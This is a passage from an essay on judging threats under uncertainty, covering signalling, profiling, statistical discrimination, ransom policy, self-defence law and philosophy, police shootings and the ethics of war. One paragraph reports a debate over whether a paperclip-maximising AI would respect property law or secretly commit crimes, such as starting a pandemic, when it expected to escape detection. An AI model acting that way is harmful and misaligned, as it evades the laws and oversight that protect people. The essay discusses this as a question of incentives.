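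In the last experiment both civilisations were weakly universalist, but each thought there was a 50% chance that the other was selfish. The stronger one now attacked in 14% to 23% of runs when it thought its rival would very probably overtake it, and in none when it thought this less likely than not. The weaker one had hardly ever hidden before, but it now hid in 30% to 50% of runs. The margin of error on the attack rates is nearly 25 percentage points, about as large as the rates, so the runs are weak evidence of how common such attacks would be. The motive for attacking is easier to accept, because a selfish rival that pulled ahead would be dangerous.

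The simulation leaves out much of what would make a real attacker hesitate. Its attacks arrive instantly and never leave survivors. Kuusela and Roy report Janne Korhonen's contrary argument that distance would deter a first strike. By the time the weapon arrived, the target might have become stronger than the attacker. An incomplete attack would leave survivors with a grudge, and other civilisations might notice it and decide they don't want such a neighbour.

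Smith's main objection is that the forest isn't dark, because space is mostly transparent and a civilisation that can destroy distant worlds can presumably build a telescope. If killing on sight were the rule, the most advanced civilisations would already have checked every star and wiped out whatever they found, humans included. If they are all hiding instead, nobody is left to kill the others. Smith also points out that earlier science fiction made the more modest claim that it may be sensible to hide in case somebody kills on sight, which doesn't make killing on sight sensible for everyone.

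The argument has also had supporters on Earth. After the Second World War, as Kuusela and Roy note, many Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. The United States waited, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war. This one outcome doesn't prove that waiting was the better choice, but a strike would have guaranteed the war it was meant to prevent.

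### Signals and mimicry

A harmless agent could reassure others by proving its intentions. The proof has to be an action that is worthwhile for a harmless agent but not for a hostile one, which economists call a costly signal. Saying "I mean no harm" doesn't prove anything, because a hostile agent can say it just as easily.

In the gate example, 20 of 1,000 strangers are hostile, each miss causes a loss of 100, and each false alarm causes a loss of 5. Suppose strangers can apply for a certificate of good character. Getting one takes a harmless stranger 1 unit of effort, and entry is worth 5 to them, so they all apply. Entry is worth 30 to a hostile stranger, but a certificate would take 40 units of effort, because the issuer checks each applicant's past and a false past is hard to fake, so none of them apply. The guard can then admit only certificate holders and make no errors. The total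 loss is the 980 units of effort that harmless strangers put into certificates, compared with 2,000 if the guard admits everyone.

If forgers then cut the cost of a certificate for hostile strangers to 20, all the hostile strangers will get one too. A certificate now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its holder is 2% likely to be hostile, the same as the base rate, and the guard must again choose one policy for the whole category. If the guard still requires a certificate, the result is worse than before, with a total loss of 2,980, because harmless strangers keep paying for a document that no longer proves anything.

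Most real signals are somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of the hostile strangers can get a forgery and a tenth of the harmless ones can't get a certificate, perhaps because they are refugees whose records burned. A stranger with a certificate is then 0.6% likely to be hostile, and one without is 13% likely, which is above the guard's threshold of 4.8%. The guard should therefore exclude everyone without a certificate, including 98 harmless people who would have been admitted if certificates didn't exist. Counting what the others spend on getting certificates, the total loss is 1,872, hardly better than admitting everyone. Individual assessment by signals can be hard on harmless people who are poor or badly documented.

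A signal is useful evidence if dangerous agents lose more by sending it than harmless ones do. The man refused at Orlando had no hotel booking, but a hijacker can book a hotel for the same price as a tourist, so a booking stops being useful evidence once hijackers know that inspectors ask about it. Openness is often a better signal. Schelling discusses the American "open skies" proposal of 1955, a scheme to guard against surprise attack. A state preparing an attack loses the surprise if it lets its rival look, but other states lose fairly little.

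A harmless agent can also give up the means of doing harm. Schelling compares rival states to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. The padlock protects the poorer partner's money and removes his reason to grab everything first.

Non-binding messages can sometimes help, though not by exposing hostile states. Baliga and Sjöström give an example with three types of state. A very tough state always arms. A normal state arms only if it is almost certain that its neighbour will. A fairly tough state wants to do whatever its neighbour does. Each can send a friendly or an aggressive message before deciding. Very tough and normal states send the friendly message because they mainly want the neighbour to stay unarmed. Fairly tough states send the aggressive message. This makes the neighbour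 more likely to arm, but it lets them predict what the neighbour will do, which matters most to them.

Suppose 2% of states are very tough, 18% fairly tough and 80% normal, and only the very tough and normal states send friendly messages. Then 2 in 82 senders, or 2.4%, are very tough, so a friendly message slightly raises the chance that its sender is very tough. But it rules out the fairly tough states, whose doubts would otherwise add to everyone else's. Two normal states that exchange friendly messages can both safely stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström find that such messages can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided that very tough states are rare. The messages don't help if striking first is so profitable that most states would do it even to a peaceful neighbour.

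History has examples of both sincere and insincere friendliness. Baliga and Sjöström write that the 1963 test ban treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union may have been sincere on both sides. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British could not easily judge Hitler's real strength or aims, and decided that trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler had no intention of keeping the treaties he signed, and in 1940 his propaganda minister, Goebbels, boasted of how long the enemy had remained ignorant. Signing was no harder for Hitler than it would have been for a peaceful chancellor, so the British could learn very little from his signature.

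### Suspicion that makes itself true

In the striking game, suspicion leads harmless people to violence. It can also change what people become, as the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 with a model of employers and workers. In their model, a low opinion of a group leads its members to behave in ways that justify the opinion.

In a simplified version, an employer decides whom to promote to a skilled job. It can't see who has trained for the job, but it has a test that 80% of trained workers and 20% of untrained workers pass. The employer gains as much from promoting a trained worker as it loses from promoting an untrained one, so it promotes anyone who is more than 50% likely to be trained. The job is worth 100 to a worker. Training costs 30 for half of the workers and 90 for another 40%. The remaining 10% enjoy training and do it regardless of promotion.

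Suppose the employer believes that 60% of a group train. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the probability that a worker is trained from 60% to 86%. A fail lowers it to 27%. The employer promotes those who pass, so training increases a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 80%, a gain worth 60. Everyone who can train for 30 does so, and 60% of the group end up trained, as the employer believed.

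Now suppose the employer believes that only 10% of a second group train, although its members are exactly like those of the first. Even a worker who passes is then only 31% likely to be trained, so the employer promotes nobody. Since training no longer leads to promotion, only the 10% who enjoy it train. An employer who checks the records will find that the belief was correct.

Excessive trust doesn't last in the same way. If the employer believed that 90% of a group trained, it would promote even those who failed the test. Nobody would need to train to get the job, and the employer would soon notice how few of the people it promoted could do it.

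This is a serious problem for defending a blanket rule by pointing to the base rate. Phelps's formula treats the group average as a fact that the employer discovers, but in Coate and Loury's model the employer partly causes it. The equivalent at a gate would be a guard who turns away everyone in a category however they behave, even though its members could, with some effort or risk, avoid dangerous company or report a violent acquaintance. An accurate statistic on that category would not show how its members would behave if good conduct got them in.

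A single employer who sees this still has no reason to promote workers at a loss. Coate and Loury found that hiring quotas sometimes break the trap but can also backfire. An employer who has to promote more people from a group may promote those who fail the test, and the group again has little reason to train because promotion doesn't depend on each worker's result.

### Adapting to a profile

Hostile agents respond to the method as well. In 1999 the American aviation authority introduced a computer profile to choose airline passengers for closer checks. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argue that this was less secure than choosing passengers at random. An organised group can learn from experience which of its members the profile ignores, and rely on them. The extra checks then fall on everyone else. The group can't learn to predict random checks, because they have no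 pattern.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, think this argument is too pessimistic because it assumes that a group has an unlimited supply of members and that the authorities never connect one suspect with another. A group that studies the system may also learn that its chances are poor and give up. But Martonosi and Barnett also criticize supporters of profiling, who tend to forget that picking out the right person achieves little if the search then finds nothing. Several of the September 11 hijackers received extra scrutiny and still boarded. Martonosi and Barnett tentatively conclude that better basic screening for every passenger might reduce the risk more than a better profile.

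A separate objection to heavy profiling applies even if nobody adapts to it. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers random checks that are more likely to pick people who seem more suspicious. Suppose a crowd contains exactly one culprit. Ten people each have a 0.05 probability of being the culprit, and another 1,000 each have a probability of 0.0005, so the culprit is equally likely to be in either group. The obvious policy is to check people in proportion to their probability. The table shows how many checks each policy needs on average.

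| How people are picked | If the culprit is one of the 10 | If the culprit is one of the 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| In proportion to probability | 20 | 2,000 | 1,010 |
| In proportion to its square root | 110 | 1,100 | 605 |

Checking people in proportion to how likely they are to be the culprit is no better than ignoring the profile. It finds a culprit among the ten quickly, but it uses half of its checks on those ten, over and over, even when all of them are innocent. Under Press's square-root rule, someone who is 100 times as likely to be the culprit gets checked only 10 times as often.

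Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) give the proof in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*. If each check picks person i with probability qᵢ, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach them. If that person is the culprit with probability pᵢ, the average number of checks needed to find the culprit is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over everyone in the crowd. Setting qᵢ equal to pᵢ makes every term 1, so the sum is the number of people, 1,010. The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

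The square-root rule depends on the checker having no memory. If officials can list everybody, start with the most suspicious and never check the same person twice, the average number of checks falls to 258, well below Press's 605. Hoogstrate and Klaassen call such methods "authoritarian" because people usually have to be made to line up in order of suspicion. The proof also assumes that the probabilities are right and that the search can go on until it succeeds, but an airport can make only a limited number of checks before a plane leaves. With ten checks in this example, searching the ten likeliest people finds the culprit half of the time, compared with about 5% for ten square-root picks. Hoogstrate and Klaassen mention Meng among the researchers who objected that, with limited checks, the aim should be to minimise the chance that the culprit gets through.

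So Press's result doesn't rule out strong profiling where officials keep good records or can make only a few checks. The better reason for caution is that hostile groups can adapt. If officials always search the same ten people, a group only has to find somebody among the other 1,000, and the officials' success rate falls from a half to zero. Some random checking of everyone keeps it risky for the group to use someone outside the ten.

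### Refusing threats as a rule

A family that never pays ransoms is following a blanket rule, which looks foolish in any single case. Suppose a victim loses 10 by paying and 50 if the extortionist carries out the threat, and half of extortionists carry out their threats when the victim refuses. Refusing then loses the victim 25 on average, so anyone who judges each threat on its merits will pay every time.

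Extortionists choose their victims, so a reputation for paying attracts threats. For example, a family known for paying might get ten threats a year and lose 10 on each, while a family known for refusing gets two and loses 25 on each. The payers then lose 100 a year and the refusers 50. With these losses per threat, refusing is the better policy if it prevents more than 60% of threats. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the freedom to judge each case attracts the threats. This is one of the clearest arguments for a rule over individual judgement, and it holds even if the judge is competent and unbiased.

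The rule deters only extortionists who know about it, believe it and are motivated by money. It will not deter someone who wants to do the damage anyway. It may also shift the harm to others, if extortionists move on to a family that pays.

Anyone who adopts the rule also has to recognise a threat, which is hard. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a post on an online forum, compares blackmail and trade with the default, meaning what would happen if the other party did nothing. A trader offers something better than the default, while a blackmailer leaves the victim with two options that are both worse than it, one of which suits the blackmailer. But by the time the demand arrives, the default is no longer available, and the remaining payoffs can look the same in both cases, so an offer not to damage someone's car can look like an offer of a benefit.

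Commenters on the post disagree about what counts as extortion. One asks about a man who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. His offer is better than doing nothing, but most people would call it extortion, perhaps because they think he ought to save the child anyway. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public. One suggested test is to ask what the other party would do if it thought that nobody could respond to incentives. A shopkeeper would still keep the goods, but an extortionist would have no reason to burn down the shop. But this test rewards people for becoming cruel, since a man who truly enjoys burning shops can present his threat as an offer to refrain.

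A more practical test is whether a reputation for saying yes helps. People want traders to seek them out and extortionists to go elsewhere. The test fits most cases, but it requires guessing how others will react, and someone who guesses wrong will either give in to threats or turn down good bargains.

People who write about future AI systems disagree about the same question of incentives. Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett of the airport study, argues that most agents with goals humans don't share would not be hostile under suitable laws. For example, an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips, and can own property and trade, will get more paperclips by working within the law than by stealing, which could get it shut down. Only the few agents that want harm for its own sake would remain a threat. Critics reply that such an AI would keep looking for crimes it could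 gain from, whatever the law prohibited. If it could make still more paperclips by secretly starting a pandemic, and would probably get away with it, the right to own property would not stop it. They add that human laws work largely because most people care what others think of them and never seriously plan a theft or a murder, so the record of those laws is little guide to how a population without such feelings would behave. Barnett answers that people learned to respect property and contracts because they benefited from doing so, and that rational AIs facing similar problems should learn the same.

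## Killing in self-defence as a model for judging threats

Human law has also long dealt with violence between people who could not be sure of each other's intentions. Homicide covers every killing of one person by another, whether the killer is a murderer, a careless driver or someone fighting off an attack. A court has to find out what happened before it convicts anyone of murder, and the same outward act can lead to a life sentence or to no punishment at all. People who want officials to judge threats case by case can use this to argue that if even the category of people who have killed somebody includes the innocent, so do the categories that guards and governments use, and the members of those categories deserve the same care.

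### One killing under two sets of facts

Suppose a shopkeeper shoots a man dead, and a passer-by sees only the muzzle flash and the man falling. In one version, the man had aimed a pistol at the shopkeeper and said he was about to fire. In the other, he was an unarmed creditor, and the shopkeeper killed him to escape the debt.

Funk (2023), a former American prosecutor, sets out the usual conditions for self-defence in the United States. The table applies them to both versions.

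| Condition | The man was about to fire | The man was a creditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attack: the killer believed there was one | Yes, he was aiming a pistol | No, he was asking for his money |
| Imminence: the attack had begun or was about to | Yes, he would have fired within seconds | No attack was coming |
| Necessity: the defender needed to use this much force | Yes, there was no time to run or call for help | No, the shopkeeper could have let him leave |
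| Proportionality: deadly force only against death, grave injury or a few serious crimes, such as rape | Yes, the shopkeeper's life was at stake | No, only money was |
| Reasonable belief: a sensible person would have thought the same | Yes | No, even the shopkeeper didn't believe it |

The first killing is lawful and the second is murder. A killer who fails a single condition can lose the defence. If the shopkeeper keeps firing after the gunman has dropped his pistol and collapsed, the later shots are no longer necessary. Funk thinks that when a customer shot a masked robber in a Houston taqueria in January 2023, the first shots were justified but the last ones may not have been. If a killer meets most but not all of the conditions, some courts reduce murder to manslaughter. The legal encyclopedia entry *Justification* calls this "imperfect" self-defence.

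### What the comparison supports

The example shows that an outward description can be too coarse to judge by. "He shot a man across the counter" fits both versions, and the passer-by could not work out which one happened by thinking about shootings in general. A government that knows only that its neighbour has called up its reserves has a similarly coarse description.

But homicide law starts from a general prohibition, and a killer has to fit one of its exceptions, which are also rules for categories. In most American states, legislators have decided in advance that a defender may kill to stop a robbery but not merely to save a parked car. About a quarter of the states rule out deadly force if the defender could have retreated in complete safety, though not usually if the attack happens at home. In Germany, according to Funk, a rough guideline allows a defender to kill if that is the only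 way to stop a culpable attack on property worth more than 100 euros. Funk wants to show that American law is less permissive than its critics think, and chooses contrasts that suit this argument. Still, courts in the two countries could examine the same facts closely and reach different verdicts because they apply different categories. A German shopkeeper who shot a thief to save an expensive watch might go free, while one who did the same in most of the United States would be convicted.

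The law of homicide is therefore closer to a default that people can rebut than to open-ended judgement. The burden of proof also makes rebuttal easier for American defendants, because once they produce some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Killings are rare and varied enough to suit individual judgement, and a mistake about one is so terrible that a trial lasting several weeks can be worthwhile. Few decisions at an airport would justify a tenth of that effort.

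The biggest difference between a court and a defender is timing. A court has time to judge a past act using evidence found afterwards, such as what was in the dead man's pockets, while the defender had only seconds to predict a future act. They also need different levels of certainty. Suppose jurors take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 95% sure, while a defender values a stranger's life as highly as their own and so has an action threshold of 50%. If both were 60% sure that a man was drawing a gun, the defender would have reason to shoot, but the jury would have to acquit the man of attempted murder. A guard facing a stranger is in the defender's position, so a trial is a better model for reviewing the guard's decision afterwards than for making it.

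The law allows for the defender's difficulty by considering how the situation reasonably appeared at the time. Suppose the man at the counter jokingly shouted that this was a robbery, then snatched a wallet from his coat. A shopkeeper who mistook it for a gun and fired would have a good claim to reasonably mistaken self-defence, which is defensive force used in the reasonable but false belief that an attack was under way.

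What counts as reasonable also depends on individual facts about the defender. The criminal law text *Self-Defense* describes the American case *State v. Wanrow*, in which a woman 5 feet 4 inches tall, with a broken leg and crutches, killed a large drunk man in her home. The judge's instructions to the jury called the defender "he", which invited the jurors to compare her with an able-bodied man who might have managed without a weapon. Most courts now let juries consider a defender's size and strength, and what the defender knew about the other person. Courts are more reluctant to adjust the standard for unusual fears, because a jury that asked what a reasonable person with the defendant's own delusions would do could hardly convict anybody. England has gone further since the 1980s, requiring only that a mistaken belief in an attack be honest, although the force must still be reasonable for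 the attack that the defender imagined.

### What makes someone liable to defensive force

A defence in court explains why the killer goes unpunished, but not why the gunman was not wronged. Philosophers call a person liable to defensive force if using it against them would not violate their rights, and they disagree about what makes someone liable.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines someone in a meadow with an anti-tank gun while a driver tries to run them down with a truck. The driver is either an old enemy or a blameless man whom a villain has injected with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In a third case, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above a sunbather. If he lands on her, he will survive and she will die. She can save herself only by moving her awning, which would send him to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks the person under threat may kill in all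 three cases, because the enemy, the drugged driver and the falling man would each otherwise kill somebody who has a right not to be killed, whether or not they are at fault.

Jeff McMahan disagrees about the falling man, because he holds that a person is liable to be killed only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are not to blame for it. The falling man chose nothing and is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses at length, is a careful driver with a well-maintained car who loses control and heads for a pedestrian. One of them must now die, and McMahan thinks it fairer that it be the driver, because she chose to drive knowing that it was slightly risky.

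Jonathan Quong doesn't think the careful driver is liable, because society is right to allow careful driving and nobody has a right to have others give it up. For Quong, liability depends on whether a person treats someone else as lacking a right that they have. Suppose a murderer has escaped from prison and his innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings a stranger's doorbell. The resident recognises the face from the news and takes aim at him. Her mistake is reasonable, but Quong counts her as liable because she is treating the twin as someone she may kill.

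Kimberly Ferzan holds that a person who poses a threat is liable only if they are culpable, meaning that they deserve blame for it. The careful driver and the resident don't deserve blame, so on her view neither is liable.

| | Old enemy in the truck | Falling man | Careful driver | Mistaken resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| McMahan | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
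| Quong | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Ferzan | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

A victim may sometimes defend herself even against someone who is not liable. Quong thinks people may give their own lives extra weight, so the sunbather may still move her awning. But the falling man has just as much reason to prefer his own life, and could fight back if he had the means.

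Each view has awkward results. Critics of Thomson object that if falling on somebody can violate their rights, then a falling stone violates rights too. Thomson could answer that only moral agents have duties, so only they can violate rights. It is harder to explain why it is wrong to use force against someone who innocently blocks the only way out of a fire, as Thomson believes, when it is permissible against someone who blocks it out of malice.

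McMahan's view puts great weight on small differences in risk. If a terrorist has secretly wired a phone to a bomb, McMahan does not hold its owner responsible for making a call, because no caller has reason to expect an explosion. The careful driver had only slightly more reason to expect an accident, yet on his view she may be killed. The pedestrian also knew that cars sometimes leave the road, so Seth Lazar asks why the two should not toss a coin. Ferzan's view avoids these problems, but many people find it too strict, because the pedestrian cannot justify stopping the car on the ground that the driver is liable.

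In *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, Bazargan (2014) proposes that people are liable to a share of the harm they threaten, in proportion to their responsibility for it. If death counts as 100 units of harm and the careful driver is 10% responsible, she is liable to 10 units. Killing her inflicts another 90, which need a separate justification: that her death is a lesser evil than the death of someone who took no risk at all. The percentages are hard to take literally, but the proposal makes sense of the feeling that the careful driver is neither an aggressor nor a bystander.

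These views also differ in how much a defender must know. Ferzan's requires the defender to know the attacker's state of mind, but to the person under attack, an enemy and a drugged man look the same. McMahan's requires knowing whether the attacker could have foreseen the danger. Thomson's requires only a prediction that this person will kill unless stopped, which is closest to what a guard at a gate tries to work out. The views that depend most on facts about the individual are thus the hardest to apply in time. Even Thomson assumes that the prediction is certain, and leaves open what a defender may do when death is only more or less probable.

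### Reasonable mistakes and public signals

On three of the four views in the table, the resident's blameless mistake makes her liable to force from the twin. Some other blameless mistakes don't seem to wrong anyone. Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, compares two cases. In the first, Alex follows Dahlia along a dark street, stops when she stops, and rushes at her in an alley. Dahlia fires a taser at him, but he only meant to frighten her. In the second, an extremely reliable source has told a dignitary that Alishan is an assassin. The dignitary tasers Alishan when he comes over to shake hands, but the source was wrong. Most people think Alishan has a serious complaint and Alex has none, even if the dignitary's evidence was at least as strong as Dahlia's.

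So the strength of the evidence can't explain the difference. Bolinger's explanation begins with how risk is distributed when each person decides alone how sure to be before using force. People who hesitate for fear of hurting somebody innocent are more likely to become victims of an attack than people who are quick to use force. Everyone therefore has a reason to react sooner, like Schelling's two watchmen in the dark building, and the people who care most about others run the greatest risk. Harmless people whom others find frightening suffer most of the mistakes.

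Bolinger proposes a shared norm that could spread these risks more fairly. Under it, certain acts count as public signals of aggression, such as aiming a weapon at somebody or following a lone woman at night. A defender who responds to such an act with force does not wrong the person who performed it, even if that person turns out not to have been a threat, provided that everyone in the community knows what the act means and can normally avoid it without undue burden. The defender must also have made a reasonable effort to find out more, must know of nothing that cancels the signal, and must use no more force than a real attack would have justified.

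Alex sent such a signal and could easily have avoided it, whereas Alishan only walked across a room. Bolinger also considers a man who hurries after a woman in a parking garage because his car is just beyond hers, and she tasers him. He means no harm and isn't thinking about her, but he could have slowed down or gone another way, so her mistake is reasonable. Belonging to a group with a high crime rate can't be such a signal, because nobody can reasonably be expected to avoid it.

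Ferzan also thinks that people who pretend to be attackers lose some protection, but only if they knew, or recklessly ignored, how they would look. The man in the garage was merely thoughtless, so on Ferzan's view he would keep his rights. Bolinger's norm is stricter on this point, though it may still permit him to defend himself against the taser.

Public signals can also improve the evidence. Suppose 80% of attackers and 10% of harmless people do something that looks threatening. The act has a likelihood ratio of 8, so at a base rate of 1%, a person who does it is about 7% likely to be an attacker. If harmless people learn what the act means and only 1% of them still do it, the likelihood ratio rises to 80 and the probability to about 45%. Attackers could also learn to avoid the act, so Bolinger looks for acts that attackers have their own reasons to perform, such as showing a gun, which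 an armed robber can hardly avoid.

The norm can be hard on outsiders. Somebody from a place without guns who points one at a stranger in Boston loses protection unless the stranger can see that this person doesn't understand what they are doing. Bolinger accepts this because defenders can't react to ignorance they can't detect.

Bolinger's distinction also shows that the action threshold doesn't settle whether the person acted against has a complaint. The dignitary acted rationally and still wronged Alishan, who on the usual view is owed an apology and compensation. In the worked example at the gate, the best policy excluded 98 harmless strangers. If the test flagged them for something they could not have known about or avoided, they may be owed something similar, even though the policy was right.

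### Police officers and uncertain threats

Police officers sometimes have to decide whether to shoot because someone has moved a hand towards their waistband, which is a much weaker sign of a threat than a levelled gun. *Defensive Killing by Police* (Page, 2023) studies such cases, in which the movement might be the start of a deadly attack or might be harmless. Waiting to see what is in the hand is dangerous, because in reaction tests even trained officers with their guns already drawn took longer to notice a shot and return it than a civilian took to fire. Urey Patrick and John Hall, two career FBI agents, therefore teach in their handbook that a danger is imminent if it "could happen at any moment".

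Officers who act this early make mistakes. In 21% of police shootings in Los Angeles County from 2005 to 2010, officers believed the person was holding or reaching for a gun, but nobody could confirm that the person was holding a weapon at the time. Of these people, 61% turned out to be unarmed, which is about 13% of everyone in the county's figures. In Philadelphia, mistakes of this sort made up 7.3% of police shootings from 2007 to 2013. Neither figure measures how often such a movement is innocent. If a person does pull out a gun, the officer will usually report seeing it, and the case won't count as a shooting over a movement. The figures also leave out cases in which somebody reaches for a phone and the officer doesn't shoot. The likelihood ratio of a hand moving to a waistband is therefore unknown.

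Page would set a different rule for each kind of situation. Suppose a bank robber has already shot a teller, ignores an order to freeze and lowers his hands. Page would allow police to shoot him. The robber is probably armed and has shown that he will fire, and because of his own violence he can no longer claim an equal share of the risk. Customers may also be in the line of fire. Page draws here on Lazar, who argues that the certainty required for defensive killing should fall as more lives are at stake. Under the formula for the action threshold, the required certainty also falls, from 50% to about 17% if waiting would lead to five deaths and a mistaken shot to one.

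In Page's second situation, a shop owner reports a man lingering outside. The man has headphones under his winter hat, doesn't hear the officers speak to him, and quickly takes a phone out of a sagging pocket. Page thinks a policy should let an officer shoot him only if the government can show that the policy saves enough lives overall, and only if police training treats civilian lives as at least equal to officers' lives. Page finds that American policing meets neither condition, because governments have not collected the data and instructors teach recruits that their first duty is to get home alive. When nobody knows how often a movement means an attack, Page puts the burden of proof on those who want permission to kill.

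In the last situation, a suspect kicks an officer, asks if he wants to fight, and then reaches for something. Page opposes permitting officers to shoot here too. Some people resist because police have repeatedly stopped them without cause, or because the arrest is wrongful, so society can't fairly demand that they always submit. Page also suggests that people who resist in protest may be less dangerous than they look. But data could prove this guess wrong, and kicking an officer is far easier to avoid than wearing headphones, so the case for banning shooting is weaker than in the second situation.

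Under Page's proposal, officers still judge each movement, but only in situations where the department has decided beforehand that a mistake would be tolerable.

### Whether an attack must be imminent

Patrick and Hall broaden the idea of imminence, but some philosophers would drop it. Suppose a kidnapper tells a captive that he will kill him on Friday, and the captive's only chance to kill his guard comes on Monday. The killing is not imminent on Monday, but waiting would be fatal. Critics of the imminence condition argue that necessity matters instead. They say that how far off the attack is should make no difference when force is needed now, and that the necessity condition already forbids force that is not yet needed.

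In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, Steinhoff (2015) replies that these critics misunderstand necessity. They take it to require the mildest means that would work, but in practice the law is much more permissive towards defenders. Suppose a defender will certainly survive by shooting the attacker dead, and has a 99% chance of surviving by using a taser. Steinhoff thinks the defender may shoot, because otherwise one innocent person would die in every hundred such attacks for the sake of the attackers. In terms of the action threshold, this means valuing a culpable attacker's life at less than a hundredth of the defender's.

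Steinhoff argues that such harshness is tolerable only against someone who is attacking or about to attack. Force against other dangerous people can still be justified as an emergency measure, but the conditions are stricter and those people may fight back. The attack must be imminent, but the harm can come much later. Someone about to fire a ray gun that will kill its victim in ten years is already an attacker.

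A captive is arguably under attack for as long as the kidnapping lasts, so the condition may restrict him less than it seems to. The case of a woman whose violent husband has sworn to kill her but is now asleep is more difficult. On Steinhoff's view, she would have to rely on the emergency justification, which has stricter limits.

When intentions are uncertain, imminence is also useful as evidence. People who make threats often calm down within days, whereas a raised knife has few innocent explanations. The imminence condition also restrains the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, because people have less reason to strike first if they can trust others to wait for a real attack. But waiting endangers anyone whose only chance of defence comes early. The two-tier approach reduces this danger by permitting some early force, but it requires more of a person who uses force on a prediction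 alone.

### Soldiers as a category

In war, the law drops nearly all of these conditions. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, retreating or cooking dinner, without having to show that this person was about to attack anyone. Belonging to the enemy's armed forces is enough, which makes this one of the harshest blanket rules that most people accept. The same law protects civilians as a class, including those who cheer for the war, unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Thomson set the ethics of war aside as too hard.

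Michael Walzer gave the best-known defence of the rule in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Soldiers who bear arms endanger the other side, so they lose their immunity from attack and gain a right to attack in return. This applies to both sides, even if one of them started an unjust war, because ordinary soldiers don't decide when to go to war. Many are conscripts, and most believe what their government tells them. Walzer concludes that a soldier who fights by the rules of war is not a criminal, whatever cause he fights for.

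McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009), using the same idea of liability that he applies to private life. A guard who draws a gun on a murderous bank robber is dangerous to the robber, but the robber gains no right to shoot the guard. Similarly, soldiers defending their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. The invaders are responsible for an unjust threat. An invading conscript who believes his government's lies may be excused, like the mistaken resident, but he is still liable.

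The natural reply is that soldiers can't assess each opponent's liability. Suppose a defending soldier believes that 60% of the invaders are responsible enough to be liable, but can't tell which. If he had to be 90% sure that an invader was liable before firing at him, he could not fire at any of them, and the invaders would win. Giving the right to fight only to the side with a just cause wouldn't help, since both sides nearly always claim to have one. McMahan largely accepts this as a point about law. He thinks the law should keep treating soldiers on both sides alike for now, but denies that this makes them morally equal.

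Lazar raises a harder objection, which would hold even if soldiers could read each other's minds. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, then many civilians are liable because they voted for an unjust war or pay for it through their taxes. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, then many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable, since some never fire a shot and others had little choice. McMahan and others answer that most civilians contribute too little to be liable to lethal force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that weakens this answer. A man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water. Since 100 litres are enough to drown the victim, no single helper makes any difference, but it seems that the victim may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape.

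Steinhoff reaches a partial equality between soldiers by a different argument. Much of the force in war falls on people who are not attacking at that moment, so it has to count as an emergency measure, and people may defend themselves against such measures.

The strongest defence of the soldiers' rule is that it relies on signals everyone can see. An enemy can tell from a uniform whom he may attack, without enquiring into motives. Bolinger's norm also requires that the signal be avoidable, which a uniform is for volunteers, but a conscript who would go to prison for refusing it has a much better complaint. A soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, and the laws of war forbid faking a surrender in order to attack, because a few fakes would make every surrender suspect. Until he surrenders, a conscript who has privately decided never to fire at anyone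 remains a lawful target.

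## Whether group membership may count against an individual

A soldier wears a uniform partly so that others can tell which side he is on. Race, sex and age are just as easy to see, but people don't choose them as a signal, and nearly all members of any such group are harmless. Still, the share of dangerous people can be higher in one group than in another, and an observer who ignores a known difference will make more mistakes than one who uses it.

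### The case for using group statistics

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, borrows an example from a CIA text on the psychology of analysis. During the Vietnam War, a fighter attacks an American reconnaissance mission at twilight, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. In tests, the pilot identified such fighters correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Out of every 100 fighters, the pilot would call 29 Cambodian and be right about 12 of them, so this one is only 41% likely to be Cambodian. An analyst who always believed the pilot would be wrong about 20 fighters in 100, while one who also considered the proportions in the area would assume that each fighter was Vietnamese and be wrong about 15.

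The guard at the gate used base rates in the same way. Ignoring an accurate base rate increases the total loss, and the victims of hostile strangers whom the guard lets in bear part of it.

The economist Walter Williams calls someone who reasons like this about race an "intelligent Bayesian", after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem describes how evidence should change a probability. *Negrophobia and Reasonable Racism* (Armour, 1997) examines this reasoning as a defence to homicide. In its example, a woman is withdrawing $200 from a cash machine in a bank lobby late on a rainy night. A young Black man comes in to use the machine, reaching inside his trench coat as he pushes the door open. She points a pistol at him. He thrusts out a hand holding a wallet and shouts at her not to shoot, but she kills him.

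At her trial, the woman could argue that crime figures made her fear reasonable. When Armour wrote, Black Americans were 12% of the population but 62% of the people arrested for armed robbery. Their arrest rate for that crime was about twelve times the rate for everyone else.

### Armour's objections

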